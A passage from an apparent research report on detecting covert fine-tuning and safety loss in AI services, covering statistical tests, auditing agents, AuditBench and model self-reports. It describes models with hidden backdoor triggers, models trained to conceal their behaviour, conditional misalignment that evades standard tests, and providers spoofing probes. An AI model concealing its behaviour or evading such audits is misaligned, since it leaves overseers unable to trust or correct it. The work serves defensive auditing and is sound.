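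DiFR, a stricter check from Karvonen and colleagues, removes most of the randomness. Many services choose each token by adding random noise to every token's score and taking the highest total. If the service and the tester start from the same random seed, they add the same noise, and more than 98% of the tokens match when both run the model correctly. Where the tokens differ, DiFR measures how much higher the total is for the choice of the tester's local model than for the service's choice, then averages these gaps. The tester sets the alarm threshold from runs known to be genuine.

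DiFR detected 4-bit weight compression almost perfectly within 300 tokens. A tester who can't set the seed can send prompts at temperature zero, where choosing tokens involves no random noise. However, the experiments covered compression, wrong settings and software bugs, not fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also changes token scores, so the method ought to work, but a small change may be hard to tell from ordinary hardware differences. Running one Qwen model with a different standard program produced deviations about as large as those from compressing its working memory.

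### Averaging the probabilities of one token

If a service returns token probabilities, a single output token may be enough to detect a change in the model. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the letter "x" as the prompt and request one token in reply. The service also returns the log probabilities of the most likely tokens, usually 5 to 20. Full fine-tuning typically changes all of a model's weights, so it slightly changes these log probabilities even though the prompt is unrelated to the training data.

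The numbers also vary when the model stays the same. Servers process requests in batches, and the size of a batch can affect how the hardware rounds its calculations. A tester therefore can't just check whether two replies are identical, and has to average N samples from each period. Let ā be a token's average log-probability. If a token is missing from one reply's list, the tester gives it the lowest value on that list. With n different tokens across all the replies, the statistic is

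$$S = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| \bar{a}_i^{(1)} - \bar{a}_i^{(2)} \right|$$

Suppose three tokens had average log-probabilities of −0.50, −1.20 and −3.00 last month, and now have averages of −0.52, −1.17 and −3.10. The differences are 0.02, 0.03 and 0.10, so S is 0.05. To find out whether this S is unusually large, the tester runs a permutation test like the one for whole replies, shuffling all 2N replies between the two periods. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give an S of at least 0.05.

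If normal fluctuations are around 0.01, almost no shuffle will produce a difference of 0.05, so the tester can conclude that the output has changed. If they are around 0.1, a difference of 0.05 is not evidence of a change.

This method needs grey-box access, which many services don't offer. On OpenRouter, a gateway to models from dozens of providers, 164 of the 710 services that responded (23%) returned log-probabilities. Providers can also make the method more expensive, as OpenAI did in September 2025 when it began requiring at least 16 output tokens for its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter. A provider who wanted to hide a change could recognise the prompt "x" and return stored log-probabilities, though a tester could respond by varying the prompt.

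### Prompts on which two tokens tie

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) get similar sensitivity from text alone in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. They look for border inputs, which are prompts for which two or more tokens tie as the most probable first token of the reply. At a low temperature, even a tiny change in the model can break the tie, so that the model outputs the same one of those tokens nearly every time.

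A model with only two possible tokens, A and B, shows why. If A's score exceeds B's by d, then at temperature T the model chooses A with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d/T}}$$

Suppose fine-tuning raises d by just 0.01. This table gives the probability of choosing A before and after, first when the tokens were tied and then when A was already ahead by 1:

| Temperature | Tied before fine-tuning | A ahead by 1 before fine-tuning |
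|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% → 50.25% | 73.1% → 73.3% |
| 0.01 | 50% → 73.1% | about 100% → about 100% |
| 0.001 | 50% → 99.995% | about 100% → about 100% |

At temperature 1, a tester would need about 600,000 replies from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that the probability of token A has risen from 50% to 50.25%. At a temperature of 0.001, a few replies would be enough, because a model that used to choose A and B equally often now almost always chooses A. Lowering the temperature helps only if the two tokens were tied. If A was already clearly more likely, the model chooses it every time both before and after the change.

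The formula behind this is the squared ratio of signal to noise in a single reply. For a small change δ in the gap between the scores, it is

$$\text{SNR}^2 = \frac{p(1-p)\,\delta^2}{T^2}$$

As the temperature T approaches zero, the ratio grows without limit if there is a tie, because p(1 − p) stays at ¼ while T² shrinks, but otherwise falls to zero, because p(1 − p) shrinks much faster than T². Chauvin and colleagues prove the same result for a full vocabulary, for almost every direction of change in the weights.

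Exact ties are common in practice, although the huge range of possible scores should make them extremely rare. This is apparently because computers round the scores and batch effects change which of two nearly equal tokens scores higher. To find border inputs, the tester sends many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps any that produce different replies. An even two-way tie gives three identical replies with probability 2 × (½)³, or 25%, so three attempts find 75% of such ties.

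The tester then samples each border input 50 times as a baseline and later collects a few more replies. The simplest rule is to report a change if either sample contains a token that is missing from the other. With only three new replies, this rule would raise too many false alarms, because an input whose two top tokens are still tied gives three identical replies a quarter of the time. If the tester uses five prompts and all are still tied, the chance that every one gives three identical replies is only 0.25⁵, or about one in 1,000. In their experiments, Chauvin and colleagues therefore average the difference in token frequencies over five prompts and raise an alarm if the average is large.

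Border inputs depend on the service as well as the model. When two providers served the same model, a border input for one had only 2.4 times the usual odds of being a border input for the other. The method is therefore suited to monitoring one service over time, but poorly suited to comparing a vendor's service with a downloaded reference model. After a real change, the old ties may have disappeared, so the tester may have to search for new ones.

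### How small a change the tests can find

Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange to compare log-probability tracking with other methods. It includes 58 altered versions of each model, most only slightly different from the original. Some have had between 1 and 512 steps of full or low-rank fine-tuning, each on a single real conversation. Others have random noise added to their weights or some weights removed. The first experiments used five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, giving 290 altered versions.

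The comparison included a small knowledge test of 100 algebra questions, which measures how much the accuracy on each question changes. The costs are for sending each method's prompts once an hour for a year at GPT-4.1 prices:

| Method | AUROC (95% interval) | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| Small knowledge test | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
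| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, so Model Equality Testing did only moderately well here. Its score is lower than Gao and colleagues' results might suggest because TinyChange includes changes as small as one training step on one conversation. It would probably do much better on a typical commercial fine-tune. The intervals for log-probability tracking and the knowledge test overlap, so the clearest advantage of log-probability tracking is its lower price.

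Border inputs did nearly as well as log-probabilities in a later run of TinyChange on nine models. They reached an AUROC of 0.9 at $2.20 a year, while the best other text-only method reached 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 at $67. They detected a single step of full fine-tuning with an AUROC of 0.87. The dollar figures in the two papers are not comparable, because $2.20 pays for a complete test every hour, whereas $0.14 pays for one sample an hour and a complete test needs at least ten.

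Low-rank fine-tuning was difficult for every method in the first run. The likely reason is that it changed the weights so little. In the smallest Qwen model, 256 steps of low-rank training moved the weights by a distance of 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, about as far as a single step of full fine-tuning (1.3 × 10⁻⁵). Chauvin and colleagues explain this by treating an adapter as an approximation to the full change. Any matrix of changes can be split into independent components with sizes σ₁, σ₂ and so on, from largest to smallest. A rank-k adapter can reproduce at most k of them, so the size of its change is at most about

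$$\lVert A_k \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{k} \sigma_i^2}$$

A low-rank adapter moves the weights less than full fine-tuning does because its change leaves out some of the components of the full change. But a gap of several hundredfold or more probably has other causes too. One may be that TinyChange used the same very low learning rate for both kinds of training, whereas people usually train adapters with a much higher one. A vendor's adapter may therefore be easier to detect than the TinyChange results suggest. Even so, a negative result does not rule out low-rank fine-tuning, which can greatly weaken refusals even when the adapter is small.

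### What testers have found in live services

Surveys of commercial services suggest that unannounced changes are common. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 services from nine providers that claimed to run one of four Llama models. They flagged a service only if it differed from Meta's published weights at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision, and 11 of the 31 did. One provider's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the published model as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Most of these audits cost well under a dollar.

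The Gao survey compared services with a reference model, so it could find changes made before testing began. Chauvin and colleagues instead used log-probability tracking to monitor 189 services from ten providers over time, with hourly requests. They collected more than 1.7 million responses over about four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per service per year of monitoring. Because they had no way to confirm most changes, they set a very strict threshold, requiring S to exceed 1.0 and be at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They probably missed many small changes, including light fine-tuning.

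Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open models. Customers might expect these models to be more stable, since anyone can download the weights and see what the model should be. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply. The other two declined to give details, though one said it made changes regularly.

The border-input study covered 131 services running 78 models. It found at least one border input for 102 of the services (78%) and at least five for 91 (69%). The search can fail on services that hide a model's reasoning, because the tester never sees the first token the model writes.

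Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 services from an earlier list of 93, rather than all 131, testing them daily for 23 days. Eight changed in a way that lasted at least four days, which is about 2.4 changes per service per year. This is nearly three times the rate in the log-probability survey, but the services were different and the alarm rule was less strict. One provider confirmed in its public changelog that it had replaced a model with an entirely different one under the old name.

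### Testing the same service again and again

A tester who runs a test every hour and reports a change whenever p < 0.05 should expect about 440 false alarms a year from a service that never changes. The tester could divide the threshold by the number of tests, as for separate groups of prompts, but would then have to decide in advance when to stop, and each test would be much less sensitive.

*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) limits false positives across repeated tests by treating them as a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money and, before each new batch of outputs, bets that the model has changed. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the gambler can't expect to make a profit. The chance of ever reaching 20 units is then at most 1 in 20, however long the betting goes on.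 A tester who raises an alarm only when the gambler reaches 20 units therefore has a false positive rate of at most 5% over the whole period, not just for each test.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to continuous monitoring. Every few hours, the system sends 800 short requests and turns each reply into a list of numbers that represents its content. It measures the distance between the new replies and a baseline, calculates a p-value by permutation and adds the result to the evidence so far. When the total passes a threshold, the system records a change and starts again with a new baseline.

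In controlled trials, the monitor detected most changes at the next check. The exception was a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, which took 18 checks to detect. A single test might well have missed such a small change, but the evidence built up over repeated checks.

### Harmless changes that set off an alarm

In the same trials, Leshin and colleagues switched from one standard program for running models to another without changing the model. The monitor raised an alarm at the next check, just as quickly as when they replaced a Qwen model with a Llama model. This also happened in a live service in December 2025, when the monitor flagged the hosting company Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to different hardware after a machine failed. Hardware and software changes like these can alter token probabilities slightly without affecting anything a user would care about.

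A new system prompt can also cause an alarm. Miao and colleagues kept the model the same but made 26 changes to its settings and instructions, testing each service 100 times per change. Claude Sonnet 5.5 usually passed after minor changes, such as adding a neutral system prompt. The test flagged a DeepSeek model at least 99% of the time after moderate changes, such as asking it to answer directly or in lowercase. A tester can't use such a test to determine whether a vendor has fine-tuned the model or only instructed it to be brief.

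Testers can reduce these alarms by deciding in advance which differences are acceptable, as Gao and colleagues did by allowing either of two precisions. This works for known variations that the tester can reproduce, but not for a vendor's hidden system prompt.

The size of the MMD doesn't show how much a change matters. When Gao and colleagues compared versions of a model on programming problems, the MMD explained only about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gaps between them. Some versions were far apart statistically but had similar accuracy, often because both got most of the problems wrong in different ways. Their result doesn't measure safety, but there is no reason to expect the MMD to track refusals more closely. Fine-tuning on booking messages might barely change a model's reply to "x" while removing many of its refusals, whereas a new graphics card might change the reply more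 but leave refusals mostly intact.

To test for a change in safety, the tester has to measure something related to safety. Richter and colleagues do this by running their betting test on scores for a particular behaviour instead of on the text itself. For each prompt, let b be the score of the original model's reply and b′ the score of the current model's. The gambler's money, W, changes as follows:

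$$W_t = W_{t-1} \times \frac{1 + \phi(b_t) - \phi(b'_t)}{e^{\varepsilon}}$$

The function φ is a small neural network that learns from earlier prompts which scores distinguish the two models. If it finds a real difference, the numerator tends to exceed 1 and the gambler's money grows. The tester chooses ε to set how large a difference to tolerate. With ε = 0 the tester checks for any change in the scores, while a larger value makes the gambler lose a little on every round unless the change exceeds the tolerance.

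Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three open models to remove their safety training and scored the replies for toxicity. The test usually needed hundreds of prompts to detect the change. Even for the versions of Llama 3 8B closest to the original, it detected the change almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts. It falsely flagged unchanged models less than 5% of the time. This guarantee against false positives applies to the toxicity scores, so a classifier that reacts to a new writing style could still make a harmless change look like a loss of safety.

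Scoring thousands of replies every hour would be expensive, so a tester can run a cheap test on one token an hour and repeat the full comparison of refusals only after an alarm. The comparison uses replies saved from before the change. If the refusals are the same, a new graphics card alone may have caused the alarm.

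## Searching for safety changes that appear only under certain conditions

Comparing refusals can miss a harmful change from fine-tuning that appears only in one field, language, format or situation. The credit-risk assistant kept most of its general refusals while its lending decisions became more biased, and the Gemma model trained in Portuguese behaved much the same as before when tested in English. A tester who doesn't know which conditions reveal a change has to search for them.

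Such changes are hard to detect from an overall average. If a share w of the test prompts falls in the affected context, and the refusal rate there drops by Δ, the overall rate drops by only wΔ. Suppose a tester sends 400 harmful prompts, four of which concern the affected subject. If the reference model refuses all four and the tested model answers all four, the overall refusal rate falls by one percentage point. Four disagreements in the same direction give p = 0.13 in the exact paired test, so the tester would report no change.

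### Clean results on the standard questions

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, show that a standard test can completely miss a change in safety behaviour. They studied emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow harmful training, and tested three remedies that developers might use, including diluting the harmful examples with harmless ones. They trained GPT-4o on mostly harmless examples, plus some harmful ones that all concerned one subject. The trained model gave no misaligned answers to general questions, and it matched the original model's score on a truthfulness test. But when they reworded three of the general questions to touch on the subject of the harmful examples, the rates of misaligned answers were 1.4%, 4.3% and 8.7%.

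Another set of mixtures combined insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. For every mixture, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers and fewer than 2.1% of GPT-4.1's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. When the team added a system prompt that resembled the format of the code examples, the rates for one mixture rose to 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1, even though the questions had nothing to do with code.

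Training the models afterwards on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless examples did not fully repair them either. They could pass the standard questions but still misbehave when a prompt resembled the earlier code training. A vendor acting in good faith could therefore train a model that gives bad answers on better ones, run the same test again and wrongly conclude that the problem has gone. The third remedy, which presents the bad behaviour during training as acceptable in that setting, had the same weakness.

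Even after a tester finds the right context, the model may misbehave only occasionally. If 4.3% of its replies are misaligned, the tester needs about 70 replies to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one misaligned reply.

All of this can happen by accident, but someone who wants to hide a change can make it much harder to find. They can tie the harmful behaviour to a signal that a tester would not guess, as in the model that Qi and colleagues trained to respond to three particular words, or teach the model to handle harmful requests only in a disguised form. Random testing is unlikely to find such behaviour. If one prompt in 10,000 happens to meet the condition, a test of 2,000 prompts has only an 18% chance of including one that does. With a deliberately chosen signal, the chance is practically zero, and researchers have proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no feasible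 black-box search can find some hidden behaviours.

### Spreading the prompts across many contexts

A tester is much more likely to find accidental changes, because the affected context is usually related to the vendor's business. The tester can use the vendor's product pages, sample conversations and customer complaints to choose subjects, languages and formats to try, then spread the prompts across these contexts and examine the results for each one separately.

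Suppose the tester sends ten harmful prompts in each of 40 contexts, and fine-tuning has lowered the refusal rate by 30 percentage points in one of them. About three of the 400 results will change, and the overall refusal rate will fall by less than one point. The affected context, though, has a 97% chance of showing at least one lost refusal.

Chance will produce a few lost refusals in other contexts, so this first round can only suggest where to look. The tester should then write perhaps 100 new prompts for each suspicious context and send them to both models. If the change is real, about 30 refusals will disappear again. The tester shouldn't reuse the original ten prompts, because their unusual result was the reason for picking that context.

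*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) proposes a similar search for auditors who can see token probabilities. The auditor prepares a list of tasks, each with a fixed set of prompts, and compares the original and fine-tuned models on each to find the task that was tampered with. This step needs only the probabilities of the five most likely tokens. But the method assumes that the altered task is on the list, and a tester who knows little about the training can't be sure that it is.

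### An auditor that reads the training data

The most direct way to learn where a change might appear is to read the training data. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, built an automated auditor that does this. They designed it for companies that let customers fine-tune their models. These companies have the training data, the original model and the fine-tuned model, and want to catch harmful fine-tuning jobs before customers can use the resulting models.

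The auditor is a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, with a set of tools. It can read individual training examples, have other models summarise the whole dataset, and put the same question to the original and fine-tuned models. It can also run a benchmark of 330 harmful requests, unchanged or adapted to a suspected attack, and write and run short programs. The auditor can use the tools in any order, and then gives a risk score from 0 to 10.

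Egler and colleagues tested the auditor on 13 models they had fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. Of the eight harmful models, some stopped refusing only when given a particular instruction or signal, some exchanged harmful content in disguised form, and others were trained on data that was only indirectly harmful. Most of the eight looked fairly safe on the ordinary benchmark, and OpenAI's moderation tool flagged none of the harmful examples in the datasets. The five benign models were trained on everyday instructions, ratings of helpfulness, protein data, text in Kashmiri, and insecure code written for teaching. With each set of tools, the auditor examined every model 20 times, giving 160 audits of harmful models and 100 of benign ones.

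| What the auditor could do | AUROC | Harmful jobs detected at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Question both models | 0.563 | 1.4% |
| Run the standard benchmark | 0.761 | 19.4% |
| Read the training data | 0.849 | 23.1% |
| Read the data and question both models | 0.788 | 20.3% |
| Read the data, question both models and adapt the benchmark | 0.865 | 47.7% |
| Use all tools | 0.811 | 56.2% |

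When the auditor could only question the models, it did barely better than guessing. Once it had read the training data, it could figure out how a particular attack was meant to work and test the model that way. For example, it learned from a few training examples how to read disguised messages, wrote its own harmful request in the same form, and found that only the fine-tuned model complied.

The best detection rate, 56.2%, depends on allowing one false alarm in 100 audits of benign models, a false positive rate of 1%. If the company tolerated no false alarms, detection with all the tools would fall to 6.2%, because one benign audit received a very high score. The auditor that could read the data, question the models and adapt the benchmark would still detect 45.3%. That smaller set of tools also has the highest AUROC, so it is probably the better choice.

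In another experiment, ten auditors examined each job, and an eleventh read their reports and investigated further. Using only the data and questions to the models, this arrangement detected 49.4% of harmful jobs with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single auditor. A single audit cost about $1 and the average fine-tuning job cost $120, so a team of auditors would add only about a tenth to the cost. Claude Sonnet 4 is an old model by now, and a newer one would probably do better.

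A black-box tester has no training data and so cannot adapt a benchmark to an attack that only the data would reveal. The standard benchmark still did much better than free questioning, so a tester with a limited budget should begin by sending a large fixed set of prompts to both models, then use open-ended questions to follow up anything odd. It is also worth asking the vendor for even a small sample of the training data, because reading examples one at a time was the most informative tool in the experiment.

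Black-box testing could do better than the 0.563 figure, because the auditor could ask only single questions rather than hold a conversation, and its investigations usually lasted about 20 turns. A patient tester could run far more tests, but without the data, most of them would be irrelevant to a well-hidden attack.

### Benign training with harmful effects

Some of the auditor's false alarms were arguably correct. The model trained on Kashmiri text sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, although its replies were not very coherent or helpful. The model trained on insecure code meant for teaching could supply working exploits. The auditor also gave the protein model high scores because it classified the training data as containing false medical information.

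The experiment labels each model by the purpose of its training, but the risk score depends mostly on what the training data contains and how the model behaves. The labels and scores often disagree because training for an innocent purpose can still damage a model's safety. Improving the auditor would not remove this disagreement. Letting the auditor adapt the benchmark increased it, because the auditor was then more likely to find subtle weaknesses in the benign models and raise their scores.

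Whether these false alarms are a problem depends on what the tester wants to know. A company looking for malicious customers would not want to punish one who had trained a model on Kashmiri. A hospital deciding whether a chatbot is safe should care about the lost refusals whatever the vendor intended, so it would find many of these alarms useful.

Egler and colleagues note that a strong enough auditor can also jailbreak a benign model, making it look dangerous. The tester should therefore try every prompt that elicits misbehaviour on the reference model too, and count a prompt as evidence of a change only if the reference model reliably handles it better.

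### What a flag means when harmful jobs are rare

A false positive rate of 1% sounds low, but almost all of a company's fine-tuning customers are presumably honest. Let h be the share of jobs that are harmful, d the share of harmful jobs that the auditor detects, and f the false positive rate. The share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{dh}{dh + f(1-h)}$$

Suppose one job in 1,000 is harmful. Out of 100,000 jobs, 100 are harmful, and the auditor flags 56 of them. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 harmless jobs, which is 999. Only 56 of the 1,055 flags are correct, or about 5%. The company would have to investigate about 19 flagged jobs for each harmful one it found, and would still miss 44 harmful jobs.

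Catching more harmful jobs would not help much. Even if the auditor caught all of them, only 9% of its flags would be correct at the same false positive rate. Cutting that rate to 0.1% would make 36% of the flags correct, even if the auditor caught no more harmful jobs than before. The 1% false positive rate is estimated from a single false alarm, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03% to 5.4%. Across that range, the share of correct flags falls from about two-thirds to 1%.

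A second check on every flagged job would help if its mistakes were independent of the first check's. With the same error rates, it would leave about 32 harmful jobs and 10 benign ones flagged, so roughly three-quarters of the remaining flags would be correct. In practice, a benign job that has damaged a model's refusals is likely to fail both checks.

A flag is much more likely to be correct when the tester already has good reason to suspect a service. If experience suggests that one in ten services with a certain kind of complaint has a harmful fine-tune, a flag from the same auditor would be right 86% of the time. This is a reason to test services that have shown signs of trouble before running a demanding search on all of them.

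### Automated auditing without the training data

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested auditors that did not have the models' training data. The benchmark contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The team trained each behaviour into the model in two ways, using either example conversations or documents describing it, then used two further methods to train the models not to admit the behaviour when asked.

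The auditor, a small model called Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a target model at length and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as successful if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, 35.5% of runs succeeded.

Adding a tool that wrote many varied prompts and collected the answers raised the success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%, depending on the version of the tool. The best version gave the target plain text to continue, without the usual chat format. Another version had the target write the user's next message. This helped the auditor discover that one model gave only positive feedback to researchers from a particular company, because the target wrote messages from people who said they worked there, reflecting its training data. Auditors using only ordinary chat rarely found this behaviour, but with the tool they found it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two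 versions of the model.

Tools that looked inside the model were less successful than these black-box methods, but an ordinary customer cannot use the best black-box methods. A hospital's website, for instance, does not let users remove the chat format or make the model write the patient's messages. The 35.5% figure is therefore closer to what such a tester could expect. Some models were much harder to test. For those that had learned their behaviour from example conversations and then had the stronger training against admitting it, success averaged 22.2% across all the tools, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

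The experiments also showed that evidence can mislead an auditor. One tool gave auditors summaries of conversations from Petri, a program that turns written scenarios into tests of a model. Auditors who read these summaries questioned the target only about a third as often, and in half of these runs they used their questions to test ideas from Petri. They became better at finding models that deferred to mistaken users (41 of 64 runs, up from 17), but worse at finding those that withheld information to protect animals (37 of 64, down from 60). Overall, success fell to 30.9%. In other cases, the summaries described the behaviour plainly but the auditor misinterpreted it. For example, auditors mistook one model's growing enthusiasm during a conversation for flattery. Human testers could easily make the same errors, so it makes sense to do some open questioning before reading anyone else's list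 of likely problems.

Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, which makes the task easier than real auditing because the auditor never has to decide that there is nothing to find. The 58% success rate with ten guesses therefore does not measure how often the same auditor would wrongly flag an unchanged model.

### Asking the model what it has learned

Asking a model how training has changed its behaviour sometimes works surprisingly well. In January 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples that demonstrated policies, such as making risky decisions or writing insecure code, without stating them. The models could later describe these policies in words.

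Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, tested whether such self-descriptions change when a model's safety does. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, which made them broadly harmful, and then on correct answers or secure code to reverse this. At each stage, they measured how harmful the models were and asked them to rate their own harmfulness. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average self-rating was 0.04 before fine-tuning, 0.53 after the harmful training and 0.19 after the corrective training. Across 15 models, self-ratings and measured harm had a rank correlation of 0.79, where 1 would mean an identical ordering.

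The exceptions matter because they would falsely reassure a vendor who repaired a model in this way and then asked it whether it was safe. After the repair, the trivia models rated their own harmfulness at 0.14, but their measured harmfulness was 0.43, compared with 0.07 for the original models. The gap was mainly in the two smaller sizes.

Fine-tuning can also make a model less able to describe its own rules. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to write recipes without five common ingredients. The share of answers that avoided all five rose from 4% to about 90%. But when asked which usual ingredients it would avoid, the model named an average of 0.16 of the five, down from 0.48 before training. Adding examples in which the model correctly described the rule did not help.

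The same model did better when asked which ingredients it would use in a particular dish. Its answers correctly predicted its recipes 87.8% of the time, compared with 77.4% for a guess based only on how often it avoided each ingredient. Such concrete questions may be more useful than asking a model to list its rules. For safety testing, though, asking a model whether it would answer a harmful request saves little effort compared with sending the request.

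A model's descriptions of its own behaviour are least reliable when the behaviour appears only under narrow conditions, which is when a tester most needs them. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) cites earlier work by Wang and colleagues that found this limitation. In the paper's own experiments, three models that had become broadly misaligned but showed it only in certain contexts never correctly described the problem when asked.

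Researchers have tried to overcome this by training models to report on themselves. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) used hundreds of models with known behaviours to train a small add-on to make a newly fine-tuned model describe what it had learned. On AuditBench, an auditor with this add-on succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best method then available. A later version of AuditBench gives 58.0% for the best black-box tool, so the advantage may now be very small. The add-on also helped identify 57.8% of attacks that disguised harmful exchanges, although it described only the attacks' effect and not the disguise.

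When Kutsyk and Zieliński tested this add-on on other models, it often confidently described behaviour that the models did not have. Such descriptions made up 59% of all its responses, and at least 99% for two models whose real behaviour it missed. Their own add-on, which they train separately for each model, reduced the overall figure to 29%, but a black-box tester cannot use it because it requires the model's weights and training data. The tester should still expect the same kind of error from ordinary questioning, since a model may fluently describe a hidden rule that it does not have.

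A model's self-description may also be true but reveal nothing specific to that model. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) finds that what models say about themselves is largely generic. In one of its tests, fine-tuned models seemed to become better at describing their own behaviour, but predictions based on the average behaviour of other models improved too, because fine-tuning had made the models' behaviour more typical. A tester can guard against this by asking the reference model the same questions. A report of unsafe behaviour is not evidence of a change if both models give it, but if only the tested model does, the tester can check for that behaviour with ordinary prompts.

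### The checks that providers run

Companies that offer fine-tuning run their own safety tests on customers' models. According to OpenAI's developer page *Supervised fine-tuning*, the company tests each fine-tuned model in 13 categories, including violence, self-harm and advice that breaks its policies. Each category has a pass threshold, and OpenAI blocks the model if too many replies fail. It tells the customer which categories caused the problem and advises customers to run their own safety tests. In early 2025, Microsoft described two checks in its Azure fine-tuning service. It screened the training data and stopped the job if it found harmful content above a set level, then tested the finished model for harmful replies before the customer could use it.

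Both companies' checks should catch obvious cases, such as a model trained openly on harmful answers. Like any fixed test, they are likely to miss changes that depend on context. All eight harmful models that Egler and colleagues made through OpenAI's service got past the defences in place at the time.

The checks can also reject harmless models. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer reports that a model for planning data analysis had failed. When the customer reran an earlier job that had passed, using the same data and settings, it failed too. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent the problem. This is only one customer's account, but it suggests that the result can depend on when the provider ran the test.

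OpenAI is closing its self-service fine-tuning. Its *Deprecations* page shows that organisations that had never used the service lost access on 7 May 2026, and that remaining customers cannot start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Models already fine-tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models, so testers will continue to encounter them for some time. A vendor that downloads an open model and fine-tunes it on its own computers, as the hospital's vendor could have done, does not have to pass either company's checks.

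## Telling fine-tuning apart from other causes

A tester who finds that a service's refusals have changed still has to work out why. This table lists the main possible causes other than fine-tuning. For each one, the middle column gives a pattern that would be surprising if fine-tuning were the only cause.

| Possible cause | Pattern that fine-tuning alone would not predict | Test |
|---|---|---|
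| New system prompt | The change disappears under other instructions | Use the same model with another system prompt or through another product |
| Added or removed filter | Refusals have identical wording, or the change stops sharply at the edge of a subject | Vary the alarming words and the task separately, and time the replies |
| Routing to another model | Replies to one prompt fall into two distinct groups | Repeat prompts in new conversations |
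| Different underlying model | General habits match another model better | Compare the service with several known models |
| Compression | Small changes go in both directions, in no particular field | Run compressed copies of the reference model |
| Decoding settings | The change disappears when the settings match | Fix the temperature and reply length |
| Serving fault | The change comes and goes, or affects only one platform | Repeat the test at other times and on other platforms |

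Fine-tuning changes the weights, so its effects should appear whenever a request reaches the altered model, at any hour and on any platform. It can also leave traces unrelated to refusals. For example, the booking models answered philosophical questions with booking details, which a filter or a compressed copy would be very unlikely to cause. Testers can look for such traces by asking ordinary questions outside the vendor's field and checking whether the replies use that field's vocabulary and style.

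New knowledge within the field is weaker evidence of fine-tuning. Many vendors let a model search their documents before it replies (retrieval), so a chatbot may state a hospital's discharge rules correctly without having been trained on them. Miao and colleagues point out that a black-box comparison with the advertised model cannot by itself distinguish a substituted model from retrieval, tool use or other changes to the service.

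### System prompts and the Grok incidents

In three incidents in 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, answered users under altered system prompts. According to Chauvin and colleagues, xAI and one of its founders blamed two of the incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update. In the May incident, Grok brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to posts about other subjects.

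A change that spreads to unrelated topics is therefore not enough to show that fine-tuning caused it. A single added instruction applies to every conversation, and from outside the result can resemble emergent misalignment. A tester with developer access to the same model could have asked it the same questions under a different system prompt. If the behaviour disappeared, the cause would probably be something in X's version of the service, but if it remained, the model itself would be a more likely cause.

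Products built on the same model often behave differently even when nothing has gone wrong. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that safety instructions in the system prompt for claude.ai improved the model's handling of harmful requests, in both single requests and longer conversations. A tester who compared the claude.ai website with the developer interface could therefore find a difference in safety even if the weights were identical.

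When the vendor hides its system prompt, the tester can try a suspected instruction on the reference model. Suppose the reference model refuses 80% of a set of overdose questions and the hospital's chatbot refuses 58%. Telling the reference model that all users are clinicians lowers its refusal rate to 60%. That instruction could explain 20 of the 22 points, though the tester still doesn't know whether the vendor used it. If the reference model's rate had fallen only to 79%, the tester could have ruled out that instruction, but not every possible system prompt.

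Changing the system prompt can also hide the effects of training. Some of the models that Dubiński and colleagues trained on insecure code misbehaved mainly when the system prompt resembled the training examples. If a problem disappears under a new system prompt, fine-tuning may still have caused it.

The speed of a behaviour change is another clue to its cause, but a limited one. A provider can edit a system prompt and reverse the edit within hours, whereas a new fine-tune takes longer to prepare. However, a provider can switch between two finished models just as quickly, so a sudden change is better evidence of when the provider deployed something than of what it deployed.

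### One model with two sets of safeguards

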